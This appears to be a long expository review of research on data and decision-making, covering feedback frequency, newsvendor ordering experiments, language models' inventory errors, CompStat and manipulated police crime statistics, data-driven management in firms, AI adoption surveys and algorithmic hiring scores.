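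Repairers with detailed monthly feedback had the fewest detractors, about 8% of the customers surveyed, compared with about 10% for those who received a monthly total. Neither weekly group did better than the group with the monthly total. The researchers had used Blackwell's theorem to predict that detailed weekly feedback would work best for someone who remembered and correctly weighed every report, because it contains everything in the other reports. The results did not match that prediction.

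One possible explanation is that repairers with weekly feedback learned sooner that they had missed the month's bonus and stopped trying, and the data suggest that some did. But among repairers who got a detractor in the last week of a month, those with detailed weekly feedback also did worse in the first week of the next month than those with detailed monthly feedback. By then the bonus had started afresh, and both groups had the same information. Casas-Arce and colleagues conclude that the weekly groups gave too much weight to the latest report.

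Small samples help explain why this would hurt. If a repairer does 20 jobs a month and one customer in ten is a detractor, a weekly report on five jobs will contain no detractors 59% of the time, even though nothing about the work has changed. A monthly list will contain none only 12% of the time, and usually includes two or more unhappy customers for the repairer to compare.

Each report covered only its own week or month, so a repairer who wanted to see a longer period had to find old emails. A weekly report that also listed the past three months might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one. The different reports had no effect on punctuality, which repairers could observe without a report.

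Casas-Arce and colleagues also note that most earlier studies found that frequent feedback improves performance, though many of those studies added detail or training at the same time. Lam, DeRue and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of feedback frequency on learning and task performance*, found an inverted U, in which very frequent feedback reduced effort and performance, though the pattern depended on people's mood.

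### When frequent feedback teaches

The best evidence that frequent feedback helps comes from the newsvendor problem. In *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* (Brokesova, Deck and Peliova, 2025), participants chose a stock level, which they could change at any time, and saw a new result every few seconds. Their pay depended on their profits. This gave them hundreds of outcomes to learn from instead of a few dozen, according to *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, a Culverhouse College of Business article that draws on an interview with Deck. The pull-to-center effect shrank substantially or disappeared, and some of the improvement carried over to slower versions of the game.

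People in these experiments seem to have learned more from seeing the results of the same order many times than from trying many different orders. In the earlier experiment, daily reports led people to change their orders before they had seen enough results to judge them.

In the newsvendor example, the newsvendor can learn very little from a few dozen results. An order of 150 earns 112.50 less on average than an order of 225, but it earns more on 56% of days because it leaves less waste when demand is below about 169. If he tried each order on different days and compared the profits, he would need about 360 days of each before the gap typically reached two standard errors. If he calculated what both orders would have earned on the same days, he would need only about 50 days. Two months of daily figures would therefore be enough, but only if he kept them and compared both orders on all of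 those days.

Frequent data is also valuable when demand changes. If daily demand jumped to between 300 and 600, the shop would see it in the first day's figure, since demand had never been above 300. The best order would become 525, and each further day of ordering 225 would cost about 1,690, more than six times the daily cost of reacting to noise. A shop can catch real changes without reacting to noise if it checks the figures daily but changes its order only when a result is too unlikely to be noise. Ackoff had described a company that treated its monthly sales forecasts this way.

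Many businesses fall between these cases. Their demand drifts over time, holidays and promotions shift it temporarily, and a manager can't tell right away whether one day of strong sales reflects a real change in demand. The experiments tested extremes, which makes the results easy to interpret, but they don't show how often daily data would help an ordinary store.

Investors face even noisier figures, and each trade they make in response usually costs them money. In the Georgia Tech release, Lurie pointed to earlier research suggesting that online stock traders trade more often in response to price movements that might be random, and that their results seem to suffer. Casas-Arce and colleagues cite Van Buskirk (2012), who found that more frequent company disclosure led to more speculation, and Bushee and Noe (2000), who found that institutions traded more speculatively in companies that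 improved their disclosure. More speculation does not by itself prove that investors earned less.

### Ordering errors in language models

An AI agent can read every sales figure as it arrives without tiring, which removes one cause of human error. But language models have learned from human writing and may have picked up human habits.

Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (2025), tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases. *AI Thinks Like Us*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that the models showed human-like biases in about half the tests, including overconfidence, but were not swayed by sunk costs. The study's newsvendor question offered a small order that would earn 5,500 or 4,500 with equal probability, or a large one that would earn 9,000 or 1,000. This tests attitudes to risk, but it cannot show whether a model chases demand,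 because the model places only one order.

Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and the much smaller LLaMA-8B a repeated version of the newsvendor problem, with a price of 12, a cost of 3 or 9, and demand spread evenly from 1 to 300. The models placed 15 orders in a row and learned the demand and profit after each one. The table shows their average orders beside those of the people in Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment. The profits are what each average order would earn if repeated every day. A buyer with the same average whose orders varied would earn less.

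| | Average order, cost 3 | Daily profit | Average order, cost 9 | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 1,012 | 75 | 112 |
| People | 177 | 966 | 134 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 976 | 175 | −89 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 965 | 169 | −64 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 893 | 158 | −27 |

When the margin was high, the two larger models did about as well as people. When it was low, all three models would have lost money on a product that earned people a small profit. GPT-4 ordered nearly the same amount in both cases, although the cost was three times as high in the low-margin case.

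The models also chased demand more than people did. After the largest misses, GPT-4 moved its order toward the latest demand at least 86% of the time and GPT-4o at least 83%. People did so 17% to 38% of the time and usually left their order unchanged. The prompt may have encouraged the models to adjust, because it called for a "new ordering decision" with an explanation after each result.

When Liu and colleagues included the formula for the best order in the prompt, GPT-4o followed it almost exactly. GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right answer and then adjusted it, citing risk. They attribute the differences to the models' architecture, but a comparison of three models cannot establish that. These models are also old by 2026 standards.

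Newer models still make some of these errors, but they also detect things that a formula misses. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini on 1,320 ordering problems, some with real sales data. Demand could shift or follow the seasons, and some deliveries never arrived. The paper compared the models with a standard formula that estimates demand from past sales, then orders enough to bring stock up to a target.

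Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494 and the formula alone scored 0.445, where higher is better. The best result, 0.538, came when Gemini received the formula's recommendation and could override it. The models were better at spotting sudden shifts in demand and lost deliveries, and could use general knowledge, such as that swimwear sells in summer. The formula was better when demand was stable and deliveries took a long time. On their own, the models sometimes mistook noise for a shift, lost track of stock on order, and adjusted too little for the relative costs of leftovers and shortages.

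Losing track of stock on order is also the typical human error in the beer game. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) finds the same error in language models that run successive stages of a simulated supply chain. Putting a more capable model upstream did not solve the problem, because that model still relied on the distorted orders it received.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested separately whether AI models noticed a problem and whether they responded to it well. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each ran an electronics importer through 50 simulated half-years. Every week the model received stock levels, sales, shipping prices, port delays and supplier ratings, placed an order, and wrote down its reasons. It was not told the underlying causes, such as a failing supplier or a lasting rise in demand. Sea freight cost $4 a unit and took three weeks, air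 freight cost $15 a unit, and each unit of unmet demand cost $20.

The score compared each model with two computer programs. A score of 0 matched a simple program that ordered up to a fixed target and ignored the warning signs. A score of 1 matched a program that received the same weekly figures as the model and updated its estimates by Bayes' rule. The second program had a slight advantage because it was given the true probabilities in the simulation, while the models received only a description in words.

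The four models identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62, and two did worse than the simple rule. In the scenarios with long port delays and rising demand, each model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks in which it had correctly diagnosed a problem. Shortages were hard to avoid in some of those weeks. But the two models with the lowest scores ran out least often in such weeks, and their records suggest that they overspent on protection. An AI agent that ran a café also ordered too much.

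Deb and Krishnan chose scenarios in which good decisions would make a large difference, and many of these had several problems at once, so the results are weak evidence about quiet months. But they do show the limits of checking an agent by reading its reasons. The two models that did worse than the simple rule named the hidden problems slightly sooner than the two that beat it, so a manager who judged all four by their weekly explanations might have picked one that did worse than the rule.

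## CompStat and computerized crime statistics in police departments

In 1994 the New York City Police Department began compiling weekly crime figures for every precinct and questioning precinct commanders about them at headquarters. The system, CompStat (short for "compare statistics"), soon became a model for other American police departments. Like retailers who wanted daily sales reports, the department expected fresher data to improve its decisions. But unlike sales, which depend on customers, a precinct's crime figures come from reports that the commander's own officers write.

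### Weekly figures, maps and meetings

New York Mayor Rudolph Giuliani thought police departments had wrongly judged commanders by their number of arrests, when the public wanted less crime. He also complained that the FBI's crime statistics came out too late for a mayor to act on them. Under CompStat, each precinct recorded its crimes, arrests and civilian complaints every night (O'Connell, 2001, *Using Performance Data for Accountability*). A central unit compared the totals with the previous year's and mapped the crimes by computer. At twice-weekly meetings, commanders stood at a podium, with the maps on large screens, and answered questions from the department's top officials.

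Police Commissioner William Bratton wanted the data to guide where officers worked and which tactics they used. If car thefts rose in one part of the city and fell in another, officials could ask why and move officers. The figures also affected commanders' careers. Bratton broke up some central units and put their specialists under precinct commanders, who could then act on what they learned. Patrick Carroll, who had commanded New York precincts before running the police in nearby New Rochelle, recalled being responsible for his command while having "little or no control over resources."

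Carroll gave an example of a decision that fresh data could improve. If phone thefts from parked cars rose near the train station, officers could check the parking lots and leave notes warning drivers who had left phones in view. This works only if police notice the pattern while the thefts are still happening.

Weekly figures for one precinct are also noisy. A sample sheet for June 18–24, 2001, shows seven robberies in a Manhattan precinct, up 133.3% from three a year earlier. If the precinct averaged five robberies a week in both years, chance alone would produce a gap of four or more in about one week in four. Citywide, robberies fell from 611 to 504, a drop too large to plausibly be chance. A commander who moved patrols after every bad week would often be reacting to chance, like a newsvendor who sets each day's order to match the previous day's demand.

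Six in ten police departments with 100 or more officers had a program like CompStat or planned one within a year, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Compstat and Organizational Change*, which attributes this partly to the program's fit with the traditional police hierarchy. O'Connell, who relied on interviews, documents and visits to meetings, thought CompStat had moved decisions down that hierarchy and encouraged experiments. Willis, Mastrofski and Weisburd, in *Making Sense of COMPSTAT*, mention skeptics who think it merely reinforces existing structures.

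### Computers with and without new management

In *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector*, Garicano and Heaton (2007) tested whether computers helped American police departments between 1987 and 2003. They combined FBI data on crimes and arrests with a federal survey, usually run every three years, that covered roughly 3,000 police agencies each time. They calculated the share of nine tasks, such as dispatching officers and tracking warrants, that each agency did with computers. The average share rose from 11% to 64%.

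The main comparison was of the same departments over time, to see whether those that computerized more also improved more. Departments that computerized more grew larger, trained new officers for longer and wrote more policies. But neither their clearance rates (arrests divided by reported crimes) nor their crime rates improved. Benefits had not appeared by the next survey either, as they might have if officers had needed time to learn the systems.

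Reported crime rose slightly as departments computerized, partly because they kept better records. Departments that used computers for record keeping reported about 10% more offenses. Reports of larceny (theft) rose, but homicides and car thefts, which police nearly always hear about, did not change significantly. After adjusting for better records, the estimated effect of computers on crime was close to zero, with no benefit. The published version, Garicano and Heaton (2010), reaches the same conclusion about computers alone.

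Garicano and Heaton then asked whether computers needed to be combined with other practices to be effective, as economists had argued about manufacturing. They defined a CompStat-style department as one that combined computers with four other practices: better-trained or college-educated recruits, problem-solving methods, citizen surveys to evaluate and plan police work, and assignment of officers by area. Of 1,768 departments, 11.4% had the full combination in at least half of the department surveys from 1997 to 2003.

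The full combination was associated with a clearance rate about 2 percentage points higher than expected from the practices separately, compared with an average rate of about 22%. For violent crime, the difference was 3 to 4 points. Reported crime was also lower than expected, by about 0.5 offenses a year per 100 residents after adjusting for poverty and other local conditions. But several of the practices were individually associated with more reported crime, and those increases add up to more than 0.5, so a department with all five would still have more reported crime than a similar department with none. This may be because cities with serious crime problems had more reason to adopt the practices.

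Garicano and Heaton call these results "only suggestive." They inferred CompStat use from survey answers, not from whether a department held meetings, and compared different departments instead of following the same ones before and after a change. Well-run departments may have both adopted more of the practices and solved more crimes.

The results also rely on police figures, and CompStat-style management gives officers a reason to make those figures look better. Suppose a department solves 220 of 1,000 crimes. If it leaves 90 unsolved crimes out of its records, its clearance rate rises from 22% to 24.2%, an increase about as large as the estimated gain from the whole combination. Departments may not have done this, but the study has no independent measure of crime that would rule it out.

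### How much of New York's fall in crime was due to CompStat

Between 1993 and 1998, reported burglaries in New York fell 53%, robberies 54% and murders 67%, far more than in the country as a whole. O'Connell credits CompStat with much of the decline, but his study has no comparison group.

The criminologist Franklin Zimring made a stronger case for the police in *The City That Became Safe* (2011). He checked police figures against independent records, including health department counts of homicides and insurance claims for stolen cars, and found that New York's decline in crime was real. It was about twice as large as the national decline and lasted about twice as long. The city's population and economy had not changed enough to explain the difference, so Zimring credited the police with a substantial part of it. But the city had also hired thousands of officers and concentrated them in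 high-crime areas, so his argument cannot show how much CompStat contributed.

The best contrary evidence is a 2005 comparison of homicide trends in large American cities by Richard Rosenfeld, Robert Fornango and Eric Baumer. After adjusting for other influences on homicide, they found that New York's decline in the 1990s was not significantly different from that of other large cities. The economist Steven Levitt had also pointed out in 2004 that crime in New York began falling before 1994. These findings make a large effect of CompStat on murder doubtful, but they don't rule out a smaller one, because a policy's effect in one city is hard to distinguish from that city's ordinary ups and downs. The homicide comparison also leaves out most of what commanders answered for.

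### Evidence that officers changed the figures

John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and Eli Silverman, a political scientist who had written a book on CompStat, surveyed retired police officials and released the results in 2010. Dozens complained that pressure from above had led to widespread manipulation of crime statistics, especially the recording of serious crimes as minor ones. Around the same time, the press reported on recordings that Officer Adrian Schoolcraft had secretly made in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct. In the recordings, supervisors told whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims who would not come to the station.

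Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014) report a larger survey in *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*. In 2012 they emailed 4,069 retired officers of all ranks, and 48% replied. The 1,770 whose answers they used rated pressure from management on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of reports changed to make crime figures look better | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
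| Average pressure to downgrade serious crimes | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Average pressure to report crime accurately | 5.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

Respondents said officers would record a burglary as trespassing, split a robbery into a theft and an assault (both misdemeanors), or list stolen goods as lost property.

Nearly a third of officers who retired before CompStat also knew of altered reports, so CompStat did not create the practice. The large increase is among officers who retired after 2001, when crime had already fallen a long way. Eterno and colleagues suggest that further declines had become harder to achieve. But officers who retired in 2008 might have been describing something they saw in 1996, and more recent retirees may have remembered more. Respondents could also count incidents they had only heard about, and the survey does not show how many crime reports officers altered.

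Eterno and colleagues also point to hospital records. Emergency room visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while police reported a substantial decline in assaults. Visits for gun assaults rose from 224 to 514. The 1999 figure for gun assaults looks too low for a city that recorded 289 murders in less than six months of 2001, so better hospital records may account for some of the increase.

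The NYPD said in January 2011 that downgrading happened "rarely, if ever," according to NBC New York's *NYPD Forms Crime Tracking Panel*. Raymond Kelly, then police commissioner, appointed three former federal prosecutors to review how the department audited its figures. In their July 2013 report, they called the audits "robust" but found thousands of misclassified crimes, according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). They estimated that the department should have counted 619 more felony assaults in 2009, when it recorded more than 16,000, and 782 more in 2010. With the corrections, felony assaults rose 2% from 2009 to 2010 instead of 1.1%, and grand larcenies (thefts of more valuable property) fell 2.9% instead of 3.6%.

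These errors are too small to explain the long decline. To report a 5% drop every year while crime stayed level, a department would have to hide 5% of crimes in the first year and about 23% by the fifth. The missing felony assaults in 2009 were about 4% of the total, while recorded felony assaults had fallen 42.5% between 1993 and 2001. Even Eterno and Silverman agree that serious crime fell substantially, according to Allinson's (2012) review of their book *The Crime Numbers Game*. But the estimates cover only crimes that officers recorded and misclassified, not those they refused to record.

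The reviewers also disputed that commanders had felt pressure to falsify reports, because everyone they interviewed denied it. According to Morganteen (2013), Eterno objected that the police department had picked the four precincts where the interviews took place. The reviewers had no subpoena power. In response to the report, Kelly said that "no system is flawless" and promised stricter audits.

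Earlier researchers had defended the figures. One argued in *City Police Crime Statistics Trustworthy, Researchers Say* (The New York Sun) that systematic downgrading would have changed the ratio of petty to grand larcenies, which had stayed about the same. That test would miss thefts that officers recorded as lost property, and the 2013 review found grand larcenies hidden in that category.

### Why crime figures are easy to corrupt

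Crime figures are easy to corrupt because the people judged by them also produce them, which was less true of the hamlet ratings in Vietnam. In the sample CompStat sheet, the precinct commander could have erased the 133% rise in robberies by having officers record four of them as something else, and few people outside the precinct would have noticed.

The risk of misclassification depends on how much judgment the officer has and whether anyone else keeps a record. A murder usually leaves a body and a death certificate, and insurers usually require a police report for a stolen car. The value of stolen property is easier to change. In the early 1970s, the FBI's index of serious crime counted a theft only if the property was worth $50 or more (Seidman and Couzens, *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, 1974), so valuing a stolen $60 coat at $45 kept the theft out of the index.

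The psychologist Donald Campbell cited their work in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programs. Campbell's law holds that the more a number is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One example was President Nixon's campaign against crime, which Campbell thought had mainly corrupted the crime figures.

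Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was explaining why the bank had struggled to control the money supply using statistical relationships that had held in the past. He wrote that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later paraphrased this in its popular form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. Banks and borrowers can break an old pattern without cheating, just by responding to a new policy, so Campbell's law fits the altered crime reports more closely.

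False reports can also make police decisions worse. If officers record a series of burglaries as trespassing, the burglaries disappear from the maps that commanders use to place patrols. The department used the same reports to judge commanders and deploy officers, so pressure to look good in evaluations made deployment worse. Auditors who do not answer to the precinct commander could reduce this problem, and the 2013 reviewers recommended regular outside review of the department's audits. Independent auditors would still find it harder to detect crimes that officers never wrote down, unless they also contacted people who had called the police.

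## Data-driven management in American firms

Companies are easier to judge than police departments, which write the crime reports that outsiders use to judge them. A plant manager cannot reclassify sales and payroll as easily as an officer can reclassify a burglary, so economists studying whether data improves management had a fairly solid measure of results. Because they had no record of how managers made decisions, they sent out questionnaires and compared the answers with each firm's output.

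### Sales beyond what the inputs predict

In these studies, a firm is productive if it sells more than other firms with the same inputs. Economists estimate the expected sales with a production function, an equation that predicts output from what a firm uses. A typical version is

log(sales) = a + b₁ log(materials) + b₂ log(equipment and buildings) + b₃ log(IT staff) + b₄ log(other staff) + c × D,

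with adjustments for industry and year. D is a score for data-driven decision-making, the practice of relying on data more than on intuition. If c is 0.05 and a firm sells $100 million, a competitor with the same inputs and a score one point higher sells about $105 million.

### The 179 public companies

In 2008 economists and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed senior managers at large public companies, and 330 companies replied. In *Strength in Numbers*, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim (2011) analyzed the 179 that had complete financial records. They scored each company using its answers to three questions on a five-point scale: whether it based new products on data or on experience, whether it depended on data for decisions in general, and whether it had the data it needed. In the main estimates, companies one standard deviation above the average score sold 5% to 6% more than their inputs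 predicted. These estimates account for IT staff, so the gap does not simply reflect a larger computer department.

Productive companies may also have more money to spend on collecting data, which would produce the same gap. To test this, Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Kim used instrumental variables, which are traits that affect how much a company relies on data but should not otherwise affect its productivity. The traits were the company's age, how hard its managers found it to change the organization, and how consistent its practices were across units. The method uses only the differences in data use that these traits predict, which high productivity should not have caused.

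The estimate was similar, at 5.7%, but imprecise, with a 95% interval from just below zero to about 12%. The traits are also open to doubt, because a company whose branches all follow the same procedures may be more productive for that reason alone. The three traits gave compatible estimates, but they would also do so if they all reflected good management.

The results for profit were weaker. Companies that relied more on data had higher returns on equity, but not significantly higher profit margins or returns on assets, and the instrumental-variable estimates provided little evidence that data use caused any of the gain. Competition may have passed some of the benefit to customers, as it did in the cotton trade. The economists measured management practices only once and assumed they stayed the same from 2005 to 2009, so they could not test whether sales rose after a company changed its practices.

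### The Census surveys of factories

A U.S. Census Bureau survey that Erik Brynjolfsson and Kristina McElheran helped design made a comparison over time possible. Of the roughly 50,000 manufacturing plants in the sample, 78% replied. *The Rapid Adoption of Data-Driven Decision-Making* (Brynjolfsson and McElheran, 2016) counted a plant as data-driven only if it met three conditions. Its manager had to choose one of the top two answers on both the availability and the use of data. The plant also had to track at least ten performance indicators, such as waste or on-time deliveries, and set both short-term and long-term targets.

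Among about 18,000 plants with records for both years, the share that qualified as data-driven rose from 11% in 2005 to 30% in 2010. Plants in larger firms qualified more than twice as often as single-plant firms. Adoption was also more common where plants had more computer equipment and more college graduates, and where managers learned about new practices from many sources. It was less common where the manager who answered the survey had been at the plant a long time.

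*Data in Action*, a Census working paper, estimates that plants that adopted the practices between 2005 and 2010 produced about 3% more value added (roughly, sales minus purchased materials) than plants that did not. The estimate comes from changes within each plant, so lasting differences, such as a good location, cannot explain it. Performance improved only after adoption, whereas the lead should have appeared earlier if productive plants were just the ones that could afford data. The gain was concentrated in single-plant firms, which adopted less often.

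For a typical plant, the extra output matched what another $5 million of IT capital would bring, according to Brynjolfsson and McElheran (2017). But tracking ten indicators takes staff time, and the comparison does not include the cost of changing how a plant runs.

The advantage shrank over time for both early and late adopters. The working paper suggests that plants learned and gradually adjusted the rest of their organization. Competition is another possible reason. If rivals adopt the same practices and prices fall, a plant's lead in value added will shrink even if it still runs better than before.

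The survey took place only once, so managers had to recall their 2005 practices about five years later. A manager proud of recent results might remember the earlier plant as more haphazard than it was, which would make adoption and improvement appear to coincide. Brynjolfsson and McElheran also concede in *The Uneven Rise of Data-Driven Decision Making* (2016), an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, that some plants cannot collect reliable data. They write that leaders' knowledge and experience still do better where little data exists.

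### Predictive analytics and its complements

The Census Bureau's 2015 survey asked how often each plant relied on predictive analytics, meaning statistical models that forecast outcomes such as demand or production. In *The Power of Prediction*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran (2021) analyzed responses from more than 30,000 plants. About three-quarters used predictive analytics, but most of those did so only yearly or monthly.

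Plants that used predictive analytics sold 2.9% more than expected from their main inputs, or $918,000 more for an average plant with $32 million in sales. The gap fell to 1.45%, or $464,000, after also accounting for computer equipment, educated workers, production methods and management practices. The larger figure therefore includes some of the benefits of good equipment and management.

The researchers used government rules to test whether using forecasts increased sales. About a quarter of plants said that regulators decided at least some of the data they collected. Paper mills, for example, must install emissions monitors whether or not their managers expect a commercial benefit. Plants with such requirements used forecasts more often, by about a third of a step on a scale of never, yearly, monthly, weekly and daily. The estimates imply that this extra use went with about 1.6% more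 sales. That works out to about 5% per step, nearly six times the 0.9% in the simple comparison.

The economists suggest that inaccurate survey answers had made the simple estimate too low, or that plants pushed into collecting data had the most to gain. The regulators' data may also have helped in ways unrelated to forecasting. At Alcoa, the aluminum company, Paul O'Neill's insistence on safety produced accident data that also revealed problems with equipment and working practices, and productivity rose. The economists cite Alcoa in support of their method, but a plant can use accident data to find and fix a faulty machine without forecasting anything.

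The timing fits a causal effect better. Plants that adopted between 2010 and 2015 sold no more than non-adopters through 2013, but had moved ahead of them by 2014 and caught up with earlier adopters by 2016.

The economists estimated the gain with and without each of three complements and found that it depended on them. Similarly, computers alone had not improved police departments' results.

| Complement | Plants that had it | Gain without it | Gain with it |
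|---|---|---|---|
| Computer equipment | Top tenth by value | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| Educated workers | Top quarter by share of staff with bachelor's degrees | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Flow production | Plants designed for a steady, efficient flow of goods | 0.1% | 3.1% |

None of the gains in the third column is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain of 1%, worth $320,000 to the average plant. The difference that computer equipment made is also less certain than the others.

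Forecasting requires sensors, data storage and someone who can turn a prediction into a decision. It suits flow production, which makes large volumes of a few products in nearly the same way every day, so past records are a good guide to what will happen next. A prediction that prevents a stoppage also saves expensive machine time. A workshop that makes custom parts has fewer comparable records. It can buy computers and hire graduates, but it cannot easily change its production method. Fewer than 0.7% of plants switched to continuous-flow production each year.

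The benefits of data may also depend on who makes decisions. The U.S. Census Bureau (2016) reported large productivity gains in continuous-flow industries where plants combined intensive data use with more decision-making by frontline workers. Yet *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, a study of more than 25,000 plants, found that headquarters decided which data to gather, and that this was associated with less delegation. The telegraph had also let headquarters take decisions back from its agents. A company that uses new data to centralize decisions may give up one of the conditions that make the data useful.

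### Better decisions or better-run factories

These studies depend on managers' descriptions of their own practices, and "data-driven" is a flattering label. In the 2008 survey, companies averaged 3.85 out of 5 for depending on data in general. They averaged 2.97 for decisions about new products, on a scale where 1 meant relying on experience and 5 meant relying on data. The questions differ, so the gap is only a hint that managers overstate their reliance on data. Random errors in their answers would make the estimated gains too small, but the estimates would be too large if managers of successful plants exaggerated more than others.

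Better-run firms probably adopt predictive analytics first, so good management may explain some of the gain. The economists still found a gain after accounting for other management practices, including how plants set targets and promote people. But their fuller list of controls cut the estimate in half, so traits they could not measure might reduce it further. The evidence on timing answers part of this objection, though it cannot rule out that a capable new manager introduced better data and other improvements in the same year.

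Productivity is also an imperfect measure of decision quality. It reflects the results of many choices, but higher sales can come from higher prices. The Census definition of data-driven management also includes targets, which might make people work harder without changing any decision. Plants that develop new products may benefit from forecasts in ways that appear only at the parent company.

The same small group of economists produced most of this evidence, and none of it comes from a field experiment. It supports a modest average gain, probably between 1% and 3%, and close to none in plants without the complements. The evidence is stronger than that for the management information systems of the 1960s, but the gain is much smaller than the promoters of those systems had promised.

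### Factories that adopted AI

The Census Bureau later asked manufacturers about their use of AI, including machine vision and software that adjusts production. These surveys cover 2017 and 2021, before today's language models were available. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants reported using any AI in 2021. Larger plants were more likely to use it, as were plants with cloud computing, predictive analytics and well-organized production management.

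McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found that AI initially lowered productivity. Plants with AI use one standard deviation above average were 1.33% less productive than similar plants. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests that managers were reorganizing production. Among younger plants, however, those that used more AI had about 2% higher growth in output per worker from 2017 to 2021. The paper calls this pattern of early losses and later gains a J-curve.

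The later gains were measured only among businesses that survived, so they exclude any that AI harmed badly enough to close. The study also could not determine when each plant adopted AI or when the gains outweighed the losses. Its instrumental-variable estimates are hard to take literally. They imply a loss of about 44% for plants whose use of AI depended on having the right skills, and 40% higher output per worker at plants that did not use AI but belonged to firms that did.

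Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked, such as regularly reviewing performance indicators and telling workers the production targets. Some older factories seem to have dropped the kind of routines that made data useful in the earlier studies. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and causes particular friction in established firms.

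### AI across the economy in 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), covers nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives saw no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and Americans expected 2.25%. They answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so the survey doesn't capture any effect of later models.

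Executives can easily overlook a small gain from AI. If AI raised sales per employee by 1% over three years while changes in demand moved it by 5% a year, they could reasonably report no effect. Estimates of AI adoption depend on what counts as use. Yotzov and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey that put American adoption at 18% of businesses in December 2025 and a McKinsey estimate of 88% of organizations. Their own respondents used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

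Studies that rely on company accounts disagree. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) counts only "deep" adoption, where AI performs tasks within a business process. Deep adoption rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025 and had no significant association with revenue per employee. With so few adopters, the comparison could miss a moderate gain, and the study makes no causal claim.

*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review, lists a more favorable study that matched a European Investment Bank survey to company accounts in the European Union and the United States from 2019 to 2024. AI adoption raised output per worker by about 4%, mostly in large firms. The gain came through capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment and software. This benefits firms but does not show that managers made better decisions. The review also lists a study of French firms, based on data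 from 2019, in which AI made productivity growth more volatile, mainly in firms that bought their AI instead of developing it.

### Missing complements or a delay

Some newer evidence fits the idea that AI needs complements. According to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), public companies were more likely to buy OpenAI's business version of ChatGPT if they had invested more per employee in their organization, research and software. Outside technology and other research-heavy firms, only the link with research remained statistically significant. In some comparisons, buyers already had higher revenue per employee before the purchase, so comparing them with other companies afterward would pick up that existing gap.

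These studies show which companies adopt AI, but not whether the complements make adoption profitable. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) describes an "AI productivity paradox," in which large investments often fail to improve results. Researchers have blamed unsuitable organizations, poor data and a shortage of specialists, but the paper finds little evidence on which of these matters. The concentration of gains in large firms is consistent with all three explanations, and also with large firms spreading the cost over more sales.

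The manufacturing results suggest a delay, but a firm may be delayed because it still lacks complements such as trained staff. A firm that will need two more years to train its staff looks the same in a 2026 survey as one that will never train them, though waiting helps only the first. Researchers could tell the two apart by recording each firm's adoption date, equipment, skills and management practices, then following all the firms for several years, including those that close.

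Predictive analytics is a partial precedent for AI agents. Plants that adopted it after 2010 had no early losses and saw gains within a few years. Most American factories had been using it since 2010, but the benefits were still concentrated in plants with the right equipment, people or production process.

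## Prediction software and the managers who overrule it

The Census Bureau asked factories how often they relied on predictions, but not what managers did when they disagreed with a prediction. Many companies let managers override prediction software. At Zalando, a large European online retailer, algorithms price the vast majority of products, and managers monitor the prices and can change them, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues.

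In theory, letting managers overrule the software should do no harm. By Blackwell's result, a manager who sees the software's recommendation and has information the software lacks will do at least as well on average as the software alone, provided the manager weighs everything correctly and shares the company's goals. If results get worse when managers may override the software, some managers are misreading the evidence or have different goals from the company's.

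### A hiring test and its exceptions

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for the same kind of low-skilled service job, comparable to data entry, grading standardized tests or call center work. Turnover was expensive because the median worker stayed only 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training.

A testing company sold these firms an online questionnaire covering technical skills, personality, reasoning and workplace scenarios. The company had compared applicants' answers with their later performance to find which questions predicted success. An algorithm then scored each new applicant green, yellow or red. About 48% of applicants scored green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Recruiters saw the score along with the résumé and interview. Their employers encouraged them to use the score but let them hire whomever they preferred.

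The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the economists could compare locations that had just adopted it with others that had not. Across about 266,000 hires, the test lengthened the average stay by about 25% and raised the chance that a worker would last a year by 7.5 percentage points. These firms had chosen to buy the test, so firms less interested in it might gain less.

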